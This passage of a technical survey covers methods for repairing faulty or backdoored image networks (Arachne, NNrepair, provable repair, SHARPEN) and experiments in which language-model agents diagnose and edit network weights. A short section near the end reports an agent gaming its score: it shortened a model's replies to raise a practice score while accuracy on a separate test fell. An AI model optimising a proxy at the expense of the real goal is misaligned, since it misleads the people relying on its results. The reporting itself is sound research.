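N_patched counts the failing pictures that the candidate corrects, N_intact counts the passing pictures that stay correct, and L_fail and L_pass are the losses on the two sets. Including the losses rewards a candidate for getting closer to a correction before any prediction changes. With one failing picture, the first term can't exceed 2, while the second can reach 201. Breaking two passing pictures lowers the score by roughly as much as correcting the failing one can raise it, which makes the search very conservative.

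Sohn and colleagues first tested Arachne on networks whose training they had cut short so that the networks would make plenty of errors. Given one misclassified picture, Arachne succeeded in 20% of runs on pictures of clothes, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs. It did better with several pictures misclassified in the same way. The CIFAR-10 network's most common error was to label cats as dogs, and a patch based on five such pictures reduced this error by 27.5% on the training pictures and 21.3% on the test pictures. The table compares Arachne's average effect on the 10,000 test pictures with that of further training on the same small set.

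| Class of picture | Arachne: corrected | Arachne: broken | Further training: corrected | Further training: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 89.8 | 5.7 | 200.1 | 3.9 |
| Dogs | 13.2 | 50.9 | 33.2 | 92.0 |
| All ten classes | 106.2 | 97.8 | 549.0 | 452.0 |

Arachne's patch was more focused than further training, but it mostly replaced errors on cats with errors on dogs and other animals. Further training changed about five times as many predictions and had the larger net gain. On the pictures of clothes, Arachne's patch for the most common confusion corrected 67 test predictions but made 89 correct ones wrong.

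A second experiment shows that a set of passing tests can miss the damage repairs cause. Sohn and colleagues had Arachne try to repair 20 errors, one after another, in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network. It repaired 15, and none of the patches caused errors on the 200 pictures used in the search that the network already classified correctly. Accuracy on 5,000 other pictures still fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, which is about 115 more errors, compared with 15 repaired.

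*NeuRecover* (2022) tries to limit this damage by using versions of the network saved during training. If an earlier version classified a failing picture correctly, comparing the two versions can show which weights are safe to change. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) noted that existing studies had reduced the damage but still had not reported a repair without any.

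### NNrepair: one expert per class

A search tries candidate repairs and keeps the best. A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and either finds weights that meet all of them or reports that none exist. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) use a solver in *NNrepair*, which can repair the final layer or an inner one.

In the final layer, the condition for each picture is that the score of the right class must exceed every other score. An inner layer has no right answers to compare with, so Usman and colleagues infer them from many correctly classified pictures. They record which units are on (have a positive output) for each picture, then use a decision tree to find patterns that go with each class, such as "unit 2 off, unit 3 on". A unit is suspicious if its state on a failing picture differs from the pattern for the right class. For each weight leading into a suspicious unit, they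 compare the average size of the signal it carries on failing and on passing pictures, and select the weights whose failing average exceeds their passing average the most.

In their small example, unit 2 should be off for a certain picture but is on. It receives 2.5 and 2.75 from the layer below, with weights 2 and −1.5, so its input is

2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875

The method adds an unknown δ to the second weight and requires the result to be zero or less:

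5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0

This holds for any δ at or below about −0.32. The solver returned −0.4, which turns the unit off and corrects the picture's class. The passing pictures add similar conditions, which −0.4 also meets.

Solving for all classes at once is too difficult, so NNrepair computes a separate set of changes for each class. Each repaired copy of the network is an expert on one class, and its answer counts only when it assigns a picture to that class. If exactly one expert does so, NNrepair uses its answer, and if none does, it uses the original network's. If several do, the user can choose the expert with the highest confidence, take a vote or go back to the original network. The user can also merge all the changes into one network. Usman and colleagues found no way of combining experts that worked best in every case.

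An expert for the final layer provably classifies its own listed pictures correctly as long as the other classes' scores don't change. Merging the experts changes all the scores together, so the merged network may misclassify a picture that satisfied its expert's condition. For an inner layer, even a single expert has no such proof, because the on-off pattern correlates with the class in the data but doesn't guarantee it.

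The results were modest on backdoors triggered by a white square in a corner. On handwritten digits, repairing the final layer raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 10.4% to 55.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.1 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the trigger rose only from 15.9% to 19.7%. Yang and colleagues' layer rewriting, tested with a different trigger, almost entirely disabled a CIFAR-10 backdoor using one pair of pictures.

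Part of the problem may be that the solver had few failing pictures to learn from and few weights it could change. For the final layer, Usman and colleagues used five failing pictures and five changeable weights per class, with up to 100 ordinary pictures added to protect normal behaviour. The solver often found no solution with larger numbers, and smaller ones often didn't improve the network.

### Provable repair: separating on-off states from values

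Changing a weight in an inner layer changes the values that later layers receive and may also turn units on or off. Each time a unit switches, the formula for the output changes, so finding the smallest repair exactly is very hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) report in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that an earlier exact method, run for days on a small network for avoiding aircraft collisions, handled only three points.

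Their solution is to keep two copies of the network. The activation copy never changes, and its only job is to determine which units are on for each picture. The value copy computes the actual output, but its units follow the on-off states of the activation copy. Before the repair the copies are identical, so together they give the same output as the original network. The repair changes one layer of the value copy. Since no unit can switch, the new output is

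N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ

Here Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights, and J(x) contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The formula is exact for the decoupled network, however large the changes, but for an ordinary network it is only an approximation that holds for small changes.

Each requirement, such as "the fox squirrel score must exceed the sea lion score on this picture", is then a linear inequality in Δ. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies a list of these inequalities is a linear programme, which commercial software solves efficiently. The size of Δ can be measured by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest absolute change. Provable repair minimises the change in the weights, so it directly protects ordinary pictures only if the list includes requirements for them. The least-squares edit of a layer also meets its condition exactly in the linear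 case, but it minimises the change in the layer's outputs on ordinary pictures.

### A one-unit example

Take a network with a single unit whose output is

y = max(0, wx − 1)

with w = 1. Picture A has x = 2 and gives y = 1, but it should give at least 2. Picture B has x = 0.8 and gives 0, which is right, and its output must stay at or below 0.1. The repairer may change only w.

In the decoupled network, the unit is on for A, so the output for A is 2(1 + Δ) − 1 = 1 + 2Δ. This must be at least 2, so Δ ≥ 0.5. For B the unit is off, and the output stays at 0 whatever Δ is. The smallest repair is therefore Δ = 0.5. The table compares this repair with the same change in the ordinary network and adds a picture, C, that isn't on the list.

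| Picture | Before | Ordinary network, w = 1.5 | Decoupled network, Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (x = 2), must be at least 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B (x = 0.8), must be at most 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C (x = 1.1), not listed | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the ordinary network, the change turns the unit on for B, which breaks B. Decoupling prevents that but doesn't protect C, whose output rises from 0.1 to 0.65. If C should stay below 0.2, someone has to add the requirement 0.1 + 1.1Δ ≤ 0.2 to the list, which limits Δ to about 0.09. This contradicts Δ ≥ 0.5, so the solver reports that no repair of this layer exists.

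Decoupling can also make the output jump. In the example, the original output rises smoothly from 0 as x passes 1, but the repaired output is 0 just below x = 1 and 0.5 just above, so two nearly identical pictures can receive quite different scores. The repaired model is also no longer an ordinary network, because it needs both copies from the repaired layer onwards. Neither problem arises when the repaired layer is a final linear layer, since no units come after it to switch.

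### From single pictures to regions

The same method can cover infinitely many inputs if the network's activation functions are piecewise linear, like the common ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Such a network divides its inputs into regions, and its output is a linear function within each one. If a linear function meets a set of linear requirements at the corners of a region, it meets them everywhere inside. Decoupling keeps the regions fixed, so checking the corners is enough.

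Sotoudeh and Thakur used this on a classifier of handwritten digits that was right on 96.5% of clean pictures but only 19.5% of foggy ones. They drew a line from a clean picture to its foggy version, so that each point on the line is the same digit with a different amount of fog, and required the network to give the right class along the whole line. A hundred lines produced 16,024 corner points. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for repairs of the second of the network's three layers and for the better of two fine-tuning settings.

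| Lines listed | Provable repair: foggy | Provable repair: clean | Fine-tuning: foggy | Fine-tuning: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +30.7 | −1.3 | +27.5 | −8.3 |
| 25 | +35.5 | −1.8 | +51.0 | −3.8 |
| 50 | +38.3 | −2.6 | +55.8 | −4.7 |
| 100 | +42.9 | −2.4 | +60.0 | −3.2 |

With ten lines, provable repair was better on both measures. With more lines, fine-tuning generalised much better to new foggy pictures and lost only slightly more clean accuracy, but it gave no guarantee for points between those it trained on. It was also unreliable, because the other fine-tuning setting lost at least 31 points of clean accuracy every time.

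### What the guarantee covers

If the solver finds a repair, every listed picture and every point in a listed region meets its requirements, and no smaller change to that layer, by the chosen measure of size, would achieve this. If the solver finds none, no change to that layer of the decoupled network can work. Failed fine-tuning can't establish that no repair exists, because the learning rate may simply have been wrong.

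The guarantee doesn't extend to other pictures or to overall accuracy. Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest test used SqueezeNet, a network with about 728,000 weights, on nine ImageNet classes and 752 photographs that such networks often get wrong. The network classified 18.6% of them correctly before the repair. The solver found a full repair in seven of the ten layers they tried, proved that none existed in two and ran out of time on one. Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by at least 13.4 points. The true drop from the repair is probably slightly larger than 5.3 points, because the team chose the layer by its accuracy on the same 500 or so photographs they used to measure the drop.

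The repaired model was proven correct on all 752 photographs, but Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't measure its accuracy on similar photographs because the 752 had no common feature to generalise from. A cautious form of fine-tuning, which stopped when accuracy on held-back photographs began to fall, got at most 28% of the 752 right. Learning some of the photographs evidently did little for the others, so the proven repair may amount to memorising them.

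Regions are of limited help because the number of linear pieces grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur worked with lines and flat slices. For the aircraft network, they repaired ten two-dimensional slices of a safety rule that covers all five of the network's inputs. The repair still corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other violations and broke none of 5,466 correct cases. But "every picture that contains this trigger" leaves tens of thousands of pixel values free, and the right class depends on what those pixels show. No list of slices comes close to covering all these pictures, so in practice a proof about a backdoor covers only the listed pictures.

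A guarantee about outputs also does not show that the cause of the error is gone. In *Bench the Weights*, a set of debugging problems for AI agents, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) plant known bugs in networks so that it is possible to check whether an agent has fixed the right defect, and not only whether a test now passes.

### Successors and larger networks

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent comparison. It compares SHARPEN, its own search method in the tradition of Arachne, with APRNN, one of the later guaranteed methods, which is based on linear programming. SHARPEN finds the units whose contribution to the output differs most between the faulty network and a clean one, then changes their weights with an evolution strategy. The strategy draws random candidates, keeps the most successful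 and learns which weights should change together.

The table gives relative changes, averaged over three kinds of backdoor, so −100% means that the attack never succeeds.

| Network and data | APRNN: attack success | APRNN: accuracy | SHARPEN: attack success | SHARPEN: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | −96.9% | −3.8% | −98.7% | −1.0% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | −99.5% | −21.7% | −100.0% | +4.7% |
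| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | −83.6% | −0.5% | −91.9% | −5.3% |

APRNN's repairs reduced accuracy on traffic signs by more than a fifth, despite its guarantee. SHARPEN did better on the two smaller tasks but lost more accuracy on the ImageNet classes. It was also faster, taking about three minutes on VGG16 compared with 24 for APRNN. One entry for another method in the same comparison implies a network accuracy above 100%, so small differences deserve little trust. SHARPEN's backdoor repairs also relied on 1,000 pictures and a clean version of the network, and anyone with the clean version could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one.

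*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods under the same conditions. It included a later version of Arachne, with a different evolutionary search method, but not NNrepair or provable repair. On CIFAR-10, Arachne corrected 5.4% of the network's errors on test pictures, or about 0.75% of all the pictures. It also introduced errors on 0.75% of the pictures, so accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet, with a 249-layer network, it corrected only 0.34% of the errors.

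The constraint-based methods could not run in every case. REASSURE, which uses linear programming to add a small patch network for the region around each failing picture, needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, which only the digit classifier among the five networks has. 3M-DNN ran out of memory on ImageNet. Where they worked, the two methods caused new errors on an average of 0.94% of pictures, compared with 1.94% for methods that retrain the whole network, but they corrected only 6.0% of the existing errors, compared with 14.8%.

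These figures probably understate how well search and constraint solving can repair a defect in the narrow sense. You and colleagues tested each method on a network's ordinary mistakes, which have many causes, whereas Arachne did best when all its failing pictures showed the same confusion. That difference is less likely to explain their results on scale, and newer work hasn't solved the scaling problem. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends guarantees to fairness, and Sun and colleagues say the main limit of their method is the computation needed to locate faults in very large models.

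## Language-model agents that diagnose and edit weights

A constraint solver needs a list of misclassified pictures and a layer to change. Someone whose model lost ten points of accuracy after a move to a new server may have neither. In November 2026, several teams gave this kind of problem to language-model agents, in which a general-purpose language model decides what to inspect, runs code, reads the results and chooses the next step. The argument for using agents is that finding the cause of a defect is harder than fixing it. If a file converter flipped the kernels in one layer, for example, a line of code can flip them back, but someone has to discover the error first. An agent that can inspect any part of a model might find faults that nobody has written a test for.

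In weight-space programming, a language model reads a network's weights and edits them directly, without gradient descent. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues named the practice in a blog post of 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Ahmed (2026) summarises their results in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights, wrote small game-playing networks from scratch, and raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. The blog post left open whether an ordinary script could have done the same jobs.

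### Faults with an exact inverse

Li and colleagues tested that question on four public image models: two ImageNet classifiers (a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), a segmentation model that assigns every pixel to a class, and a detector that draws boxes around objects. They planted three kinds of deployment fault. Some change the image before it reaches the model, for example by reversing the colour channels, inverting the brightness or rotating the picture. Others change the stored weights, by flipping kernels, exchanging two blocks of layers or shuffling a layer's input channels. The rest change how software reads the output, for example by shifting every class by one.

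The agent could edit only the weights, even when the fault was in the images. That is often enough. Take a unit that computes wx + b from a pixel x, and suppose the new system sends the negative, x′ = 1 − x. Since x = 1 − x′,

wx + b = −wx′ + (b + w)

so changing the weight to −w and the constant to b + w restores the output. With w = 2, b = −1 and x = 0.8, the unit should output 0.6. It now receives 0.2 and outputs −0.6, but after the edit it outputs −2 × 0.2 + 1 = 0.6 again.

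Flipped kernels and exchanged blocks are even simpler to repair, because applying the fault again undoes it. Shuffled channels can also be reversed, but a layer with 256 input channels has 256! possible orders, and the agent has to infer the right one by matching statistics between layers. If the fault erased averages that the model stored during training, the agent can only estimate them from the images it has.

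The agent was Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic. It received the model's weights, some unlabelled images, and 500 labelled images for classification or 200 for the other tasks. It could use a tool to run the model up to 50 times, with the same limit of 500 or 200 images per run. The tool returned predictions and the outputs of any layer, and the agent could also use it to test an edit. The agent was not allowed to use gradients, other copies of the model or the internet. In all but the first round, the instructions warned that the model might have no fault.

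Li and colleagues settled on the comparison methods before running any agent. One was a "try-all" procedure that searched a library of repair scripts for the script or pair of scripts that worked best on the labelled images. The others were fine-tuning on the same images and entropy minimisation, which adjusts the normalisation layers to make the model's predictions more confident. They also used the answer key to build a near-perfect edit for each fault, which showed that every fault could be repaired.

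The table counts a model as repaired if the edit won back at least 80% of the lost score.

| Round | Faulted models | Repaired | Wrongly declared sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, agent told of a fault | 42 | 41 | 1 |
| Classification, not told | 24 | 14 | 4 |
| Vision transformer, repeated with and without reference statistics | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Segmentation, first round | 15 | 15 | 0 |
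| Segmentation, harder faults | 18 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Segmentation, unpublished weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Segmentation, new fault types | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 123 | 12 |

The 183 runs also included 21 models with no fault, and the agent edited none of them. Excluding the first round, in which the agent knew there was a fault, it repaired 82 of 120 models (68%).

These results support the view that diagnosis is the hard part. The agent repaired the fault in 115 of the 124 runs where it correctly identified both the fault and its location, in 8 of the 25 where its diagnosis was partly right, and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. Language models judged the diagnoses, but they used written criteria, and a second judge agreed with the first on 154 of the 156 diagnoses it checked.

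The agent's caution is at least as valuable as its repairs. None of its edits lowered a score by more than half a point. The standard remedies did much more damage when Li and colleagues applied them to sound models. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 1.9 and 13 points, and re-estimating the stored averages lowered the detector's score by about 26 points. The agent left all 21 sound models unedited, but that is a small sample. An agent that wrongly edited 13% of sound models would still leave all 21 alone about one time in twenty.

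### Could a script do the same?

The agent did only as well as the script library on faults that the library covered. Li and colleagues then wrote the strongest script they could, using everything they had learned from the faults and the agent's solutions. It looks for layers whose activations seem abnormal, tries a list of possible repairs on each, and accepts a repair if the score rises by at least a point on each half of the labelled images. This script repaired 30 of 48 faulted segmentation and detection models, the agent repaired 33, and neither edited a model without a fault.

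The script was written with hindsight, so Li and colleagues created five more types of fault that were new to both the script and the agent. The agent repaired all 15 models, typically with four runs of the model, while the script repaired 4. The figures are median recoveries over three models, where 1 is full restoration.

| New fault | Agent | Script | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
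| Sign of one layer's weights reversed | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Kernels shifted by one position | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Input channels in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Three pairs of classes exchanged | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Weights and constants of a normalisation layer exchanged | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

The agent used different evidence to find each fault. For example, a reversed sign made a layer's average activation the exact negative of the stored average but left the spread unchanged. The agent found the exchanged classes by comparing the model's final layer with an auxiliary layer that the designers had used only in training.

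The comparison is one-sided, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose new faults that the script didn't cover, and five more lines in its list of repairs would have covered them. Fine-tuning also did well enough on two of the five faults to count as a repair. But someone has to think of each fault before adding it to a script, and the agent didn't need anyone to do that. A sensible approach is to use scripts for known faults and an agent for unknown ones, then add whatever the agent finds to the script. If the original model is still available, comparing it directly with the faulty copy will usually be quicker than using a script or an agent.

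### Why the agent needs a reference

The agent's main clue on the ResNet-50 was a record that the model carries with it. Batch normalisation layers rescale activations, and they store the mean and variance that each channel had during training. If v is a channel's stored variance and v̂ the variance measured on the new images, the deviation of a layer is

d = median over channels of |log(v̂ / v)|

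A channel whose variance has dropped from 4 to 1 contributes log 4, or about 1.39, while an unchanged channel contributes 0. The fault is probably in the first layer where d jumps.

The vision transformer stores nothing of this kind, and in the second round the agent wrongly declared four faulty classifiers sound, all of them vision transformers. To test whether the missing record was the reason, Li and colleagues repeated the twelve faulted cases with and without reference statistics from the intact model. The agent repaired eight cases and missed none with the statistics, compared with four repaired and four missed without them. The statistics also cut the median number of model runs from 11 to 6.

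Three scripts given the same reference repaired none of the twelve faulted models, and one of the scripts lowered the accuracy of all three sound models by 1.1 to 1.8 points. A simple detector based on the reference flagged all twelve faulted models and one sound model. So a script can often detect a fault, but the agent was better at identifying the specific cause of an abnormal layer.

A misleading reference can be as bad as none. The detector's normalisation layers hold averages that don't match its own activations, even when it is intact. The agent repaired only 7 of 15 faulted detectors. It repaired none of the three with flipped kernels, although it had always repaired that fault in the other models when it was the only one. In two of the three detectors, the flip had lowered the score by 5 and 9 points. The agent attributed these drops to sampling noise on 200 images and declared both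 models sound after at most five runs. The misleading averages are a plausible explanation for the failures, but a less secure one than for the transformer, because Li and colleagues didn't test whether supplying good statistics would fix the problem.

The agent can sometimes repair a model without relying on stored statistics. In one test, Li and colleagues flipped the kernels in six layers of the segmentation model, then recomputed all its stored averages to match the faulty activations. They expected the agent to succeed in at most one of three attempts, but it succeeded in all three because it noticed that the usual pattern of weights within those kernels was reversed. Each repair took 47 or 48 of the 50 permitted runs.

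### Reading a fault from the biases

The best example of a diagnosis from the weights alone is the detector's. Li and colleagues had added 6 to the constant, or bias, of its "background" class, so the detector misclassified many objects as background. The agent had no intact copy to show the correct bias, but it didn't need one because training leaves a pattern in the biases.

Let β_k be the bias of class k and p_k the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. If y is the right class, the training loss is −log p_y, and its gradient is

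∂L/∂β_k = p_k − 1 for k = y, and p_k for every other class

The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients add up to 1 − 1 = 0. For three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the first class is correct, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A training step of size 0.1 changes the biases by 0.03, −0.02 and −0.01, which leaves their sum unchanged.

The same holds at every step of ordinary gradient descent, and the usual penalty on large weights can only pull the sum towards zero. So if the biases started near zero, they should still add up to about zero after training. The agent found a sum of 6.03, all of it due to the background class, and subtracted it. It could also check that nobody had altered the weights of the same layer, because the same rule applies to their sums over the classes.

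The agent needed no labelled images for this in two of the three runs, and all three repairs were complete. Fine-tuning the last layer recovered 0.67. A nonzero sum is weaker evidence of a fault if the model was trained with an optimiser such as Adam, which scales each bias's gradient separately and so can make the sum drift.

### Shuffled channels and second faults

The agent was least reliable at repairing shuffled channels. In the segmentation model, it located the shuffled layer in all three runs but restored the channel order in only one. In the other two, it switched off the damaged branch of the network, which recovered less than a third of the lost performance. On ResNet-50 classifiers with a partial shuffle, entropy minimisation had a median recovery of 0.72 and beat the agent in two cases out of three.

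The agent also tended to stop after finding one fault. When Li and colleagues combined shuffled channels with a flipped kernel elsewhere, the agent never found the flipped kernel in nine runs on the vision transformer or three on the segmentation model, but it found both faults in two of three ResNet-50 classifiers. Some models in the "repaired" column still contain a fault. When inverted images were paired with a scrambled weight tensor, undoing the inversion alone recovered over 90% of the lost score.

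Faro and colleagues built 42 problems around this weakness. Each network has two or three bugs that don't stand out in the weights, and undoing any one of them recovers less than 20% of the loss. With 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 16% on average and only 6.5% on image classifiers, so its success on single faults is little evidence of how well it handles well-hidden combinations. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model released on 17 November, recovered 80% on average and 96.5% on image classifiers.

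Most agents in these tests located the bugs, but they often failed afterwards by undoing a correct edit because the score hadn't yet changed. Repair can therefore be hard even when the agent knows the cause, since a correct edit may look useless until the faults that interact with it are also fixed.

### Editing a defect the network has learned

Ropinski and Kranz tested agents on learned defects, such as a classifier confusing two classes. Unlike a model with flipped kernels, such a classifier has no earlier working state for a repair to restore. Although they told the agent what kind of change they wanted, its edits did more damage than those of Li and colleagues.

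Each request came with 64 reference images and a few support images labeled with the class the network should assign them. There were eight support images for correcting a confusion or poor performance on a subgroup, and five for moving a concept, such as one species of bird, to a different class. The agent saw the network's responses to the images but not the images themselves. It could run the network up to 20 times, read weights up to 30 times and make up to eight edits. The main measure was the net score, defined as success minus side effect.

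GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 performed about equally well and almost always edited the final layer. Opus made the rank-one edits that other repairers derive from a formula, and typically changed the weights of only 11 to 64 features in two rows. Astra spread smaller changes over many more features, and in 62 of its 292 runs it rewrote the whole layer.

The first edit brought the agents close to their final net score but lowered overall accuracy by about 10 points for Opus and 5 to 10 for Astra. Later edits recovered much of this loss, and accuracy ended 3 to 4 points below where it had started. Allowing Opus twelve edits instead of eight made no clear difference. Weaker models did worse. With Gemma-4-26B, a small open model, accuracy kept falling as the edits continued and ended 10 to 18 points below where it had started.

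The 64 reference images may be too few to guide the agent further. An edit that spoils 3% of all predictions will spoil about two of the 64 on average and has a 14% chance of spoiling none.

### Training a network to be easy to edit

Ropinski and Kranz also tried to make the networks themselves easier to edit. Their method, Edit-Ready Training, rehearses edits while the network trains. Each rehearsal takes four support images of a concept and finds the direction d in which their average features, μ_S, differ most from those of other images. In one version, d is 1 for the eight features that differ most and 0 for the rest. The method then makes a temporary edit that shifts the concept from class y to class t, with strength

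β = (m + 1) / (2 μ_S · d)

where m is the average lead of y over t on the support images. If y leads by 3 and μ_S · d is 2, then β is 1. The edit shifts the balance by 2β μ_S · d = 4, so t now leads by 1.

Training then minimises

L = L_class + λ₁ L_query + λ₂ L_ref

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. L_query is high if the temporary edit fails on new images of the same concept, and L_ref is high if the edit changes the predictions for other images. After each step, the method discards the temporary edit and keeps only the update to the underlying weights, so the network gradually learns features that a small edit can separate.

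Preparation raised the mean net score from 0.63 to 0.74 for Astra and from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus. The gain was largest where standard networks were hard to edit. For confusions in Entity-30, a set of ImageNet photographs in 30 broad classes, Astra's score rose from 0.46 to 0.79 and Opus's from 0.44 to 0.74. Preparation added little on four of the nine combinations of task and network, where standard networks were already easy to edit. An older method that rehearses gradient steps instead of agents' edits reached 0.71 for Astra and 0.68 for Opus, which isn't significantly worse, so the benefit probably comes from rehearsing edits in general.

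However, the higher net score did not come from less collateral damage. The table shows Opus's results on the five repair tasks, with the change in overall accuracy in percentage points.

| Repair | Errors corrected: standard | Errors corrected: edit-ready | Accuracy change: standard | Accuracy change: edit-ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 confusion, ResNet-18 | 61% | 64% | −0.8 | −1.5 |
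| CIFAR-100 confusion, vision transformer | 62% | 74% | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Entity-30 confusion, ResNet-50 | 45% | 77% | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| PACS sketches, ResNet-18 | 78% | 79% | −3.4 | −5.4 |
| PACS sketches, vision transformer | 88% | 91% | −4.1 | −6.6 |

The average loss of accuracy on these tasks rose from 1.9 points to 3.2. The tasks that move a concept to another class are less useful for this comparison, because accuracy is still measured against the old labels, so every successful change counts as an error. In the repair tasks, every corrected image raises accuracy, but all ten averages fell. On average, then, the edits caused more mistakes than they fixed, and they were worthwhile only if the targeted errors are much more serious than the others.

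Edit-Ready Training also has to happen before anyone finds the defect. Someone with a finished network would have to retrain it, and could then correct the training data directly.

### Do agents only recognise famous models?

An agent may seem to understand a network when it is remembering a public one. Ahmed tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers as plain text, without any tools. Opus correctly named CIFAR-10 and found which outputs stood for vehicles and which for animals. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, Opus still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it assumed the standard class order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a satellite-photograph classifier with 99.57% accuracy for an animal classifier.

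Most of these tests ran only once, and none involved editing. They show that a confident account of what a network's classes mean may come from memory. But Opus was good at local arithmetic. For example, it worked out from the normalisation statistics that one network had stopped training after about three steps. The diagnoses in the study by Li and colleagues mostly rely on similar arithmetic, such as adding up biases or comparing variances, which doesn't require knowing what any class means.

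Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the agent relied on remembered weights. They fine-tuned the segmentation model, shuffled its internal channels without changing its outputs, and never published the result. The agent repaired 8 of 9 faulted copies of this model and 9 of 9 of the public version, so remembered values can't explain the repairs. Fine-tuning had changed the weights by only about 4%, so general knowledge of how such networks look may still have helped, though a human engineer would use that too.

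The way an experimenter plants a fault can also reveal where it is. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) worked with two models that answer questions about pictures. Their weights have 16-bit precision but are stored as 32-bit numbers, so the last 16 bits of every healthy weight are zero. Planting a fault by multiplying some weights by a constant in 32-bit arithmetic leaves nonzero values in those bits, which identify exactly the damaged weights.

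GPT-6 Astra found these marks without being told about them. On the first model, it raised accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, about the level of the intact model. Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits, which left the model's answers to the test questions unchanged. After this rounding, the agent's repair brought accuracy to only 38.8%. On the second model, the rounding reduced the gain from about 17 points to 4.

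This is a serious warning for anyone who tests repairs on planted faults, but it probably doesn't explain Li and colleagues' results. Most of their faults rearrange stored numbers or reverse their signs, which leaves no such marks. Aluguvelly's agent failed to find swapped rows or columns unaided, but it had less information. It could read the weights and see overall scores, while Li and colleagues' agent could also see every layer's outputs.

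Aluguvelly also compared the agent with gradient descent on the rounded version of the first model. The agent gained 19.7 points when given a hint about which statistic to look at, while fine-tuning one matrix on the same few examples gained 36.5. Fine-tuning restored almost none of the original weights, so it compensated for the fault without undoing it, which may be enough for someone who only wants to recover the accuracy.

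### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

The small model's score on the mathematics test rose because the edit let it finish its answers. Before the edit, 93% of its answers hit the length limit because it kept repeating itself. Edits barely changed the score of another model that rarely got stuck. Takehi and colleagues concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle to using an ability the model already has but can't add one it lacks.

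Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, tested such an agent, Claude Opus 5.5, on a small model that reads text in images. Over twelve runs on six tasks, the agent mostly changed how the model wrote its answers and hardly affected what it could read. On English handwriting, the share of wrong words fell by about 40%, mainly because the agent made the model put a space before punctuation marks, as the reference texts do, but the share of wrong characters barely changed. On printed English pages, getting the model to start in the right format cut character errors by 46%. The model read Arabic handwriting badly, and no edit fixed its misreadings. None of the final repairs changed the part of the model that processes the image.

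Many defects in image classifiers can be repaired by removing whatever keeps the network from using features it has already learned. Experiments with refitting only the final layer showed that a classifier that relies on a background or a watermark has usually learned the proper features as well. Agents also corrected most of the misclassified sketches in PACS by editing little more than the final layer, so the network must largely have had the features for recognising them. A network that never learned to tell two classes apart needs training on more pictures.

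Hennara and colleagues also found that an agent improves whatever its score measures. In visual mathematics, about two thirds of the model's replies exceeded a 256-token limit, so the agent shortened them. This raised the practice score, but accuracy on a separate test fell from 24.8% to 17.1% because harder questions need longer reasoning. Similarly, an agent scored only on the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs has no incentive to remove a backdoor.

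## Whether defects can be located, and whether locating them helps

Most repairs depend on choosing where in the network to act. Yang and colleagues scored layers, Arachne ranked weights, and the suppression methods looked for a feature direction, while language-model agents that edited learned defects nearly always went straight to the final layer. Locating a defect can mean finding the images that show it, the part of the network that carries it, or the part where an edit repairs it best. Experiments on language models suggest that an edit often works best somewhere other than the part that carries the defect.

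### Sorting images by what the network used

Someone who suspects a defect without knowing what it is can look at heat maps of the network's predictions. A single heat map is weak evidence because many pictures may lack the spurious feature, and a training set can contain thousands of pictures, too many to check one by one. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts the heat maps into clusters, so a person only has to judge what each cluster has in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy in 2019, in the study that found the tagged horses.

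The heat maps usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the class score among the units of the layer below, then repeats the step until it reaches the pixels. If unit i contributes z_ij to the input of unit j, and unit j has relevance R_j, then unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the class score.

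SpRAy then measures how similar each pair of heat maps h_i and h_j is:

s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

It keeps this number only for close neighbours and sets the others to zero. With S as the table of similarities and D as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the next step is to compute

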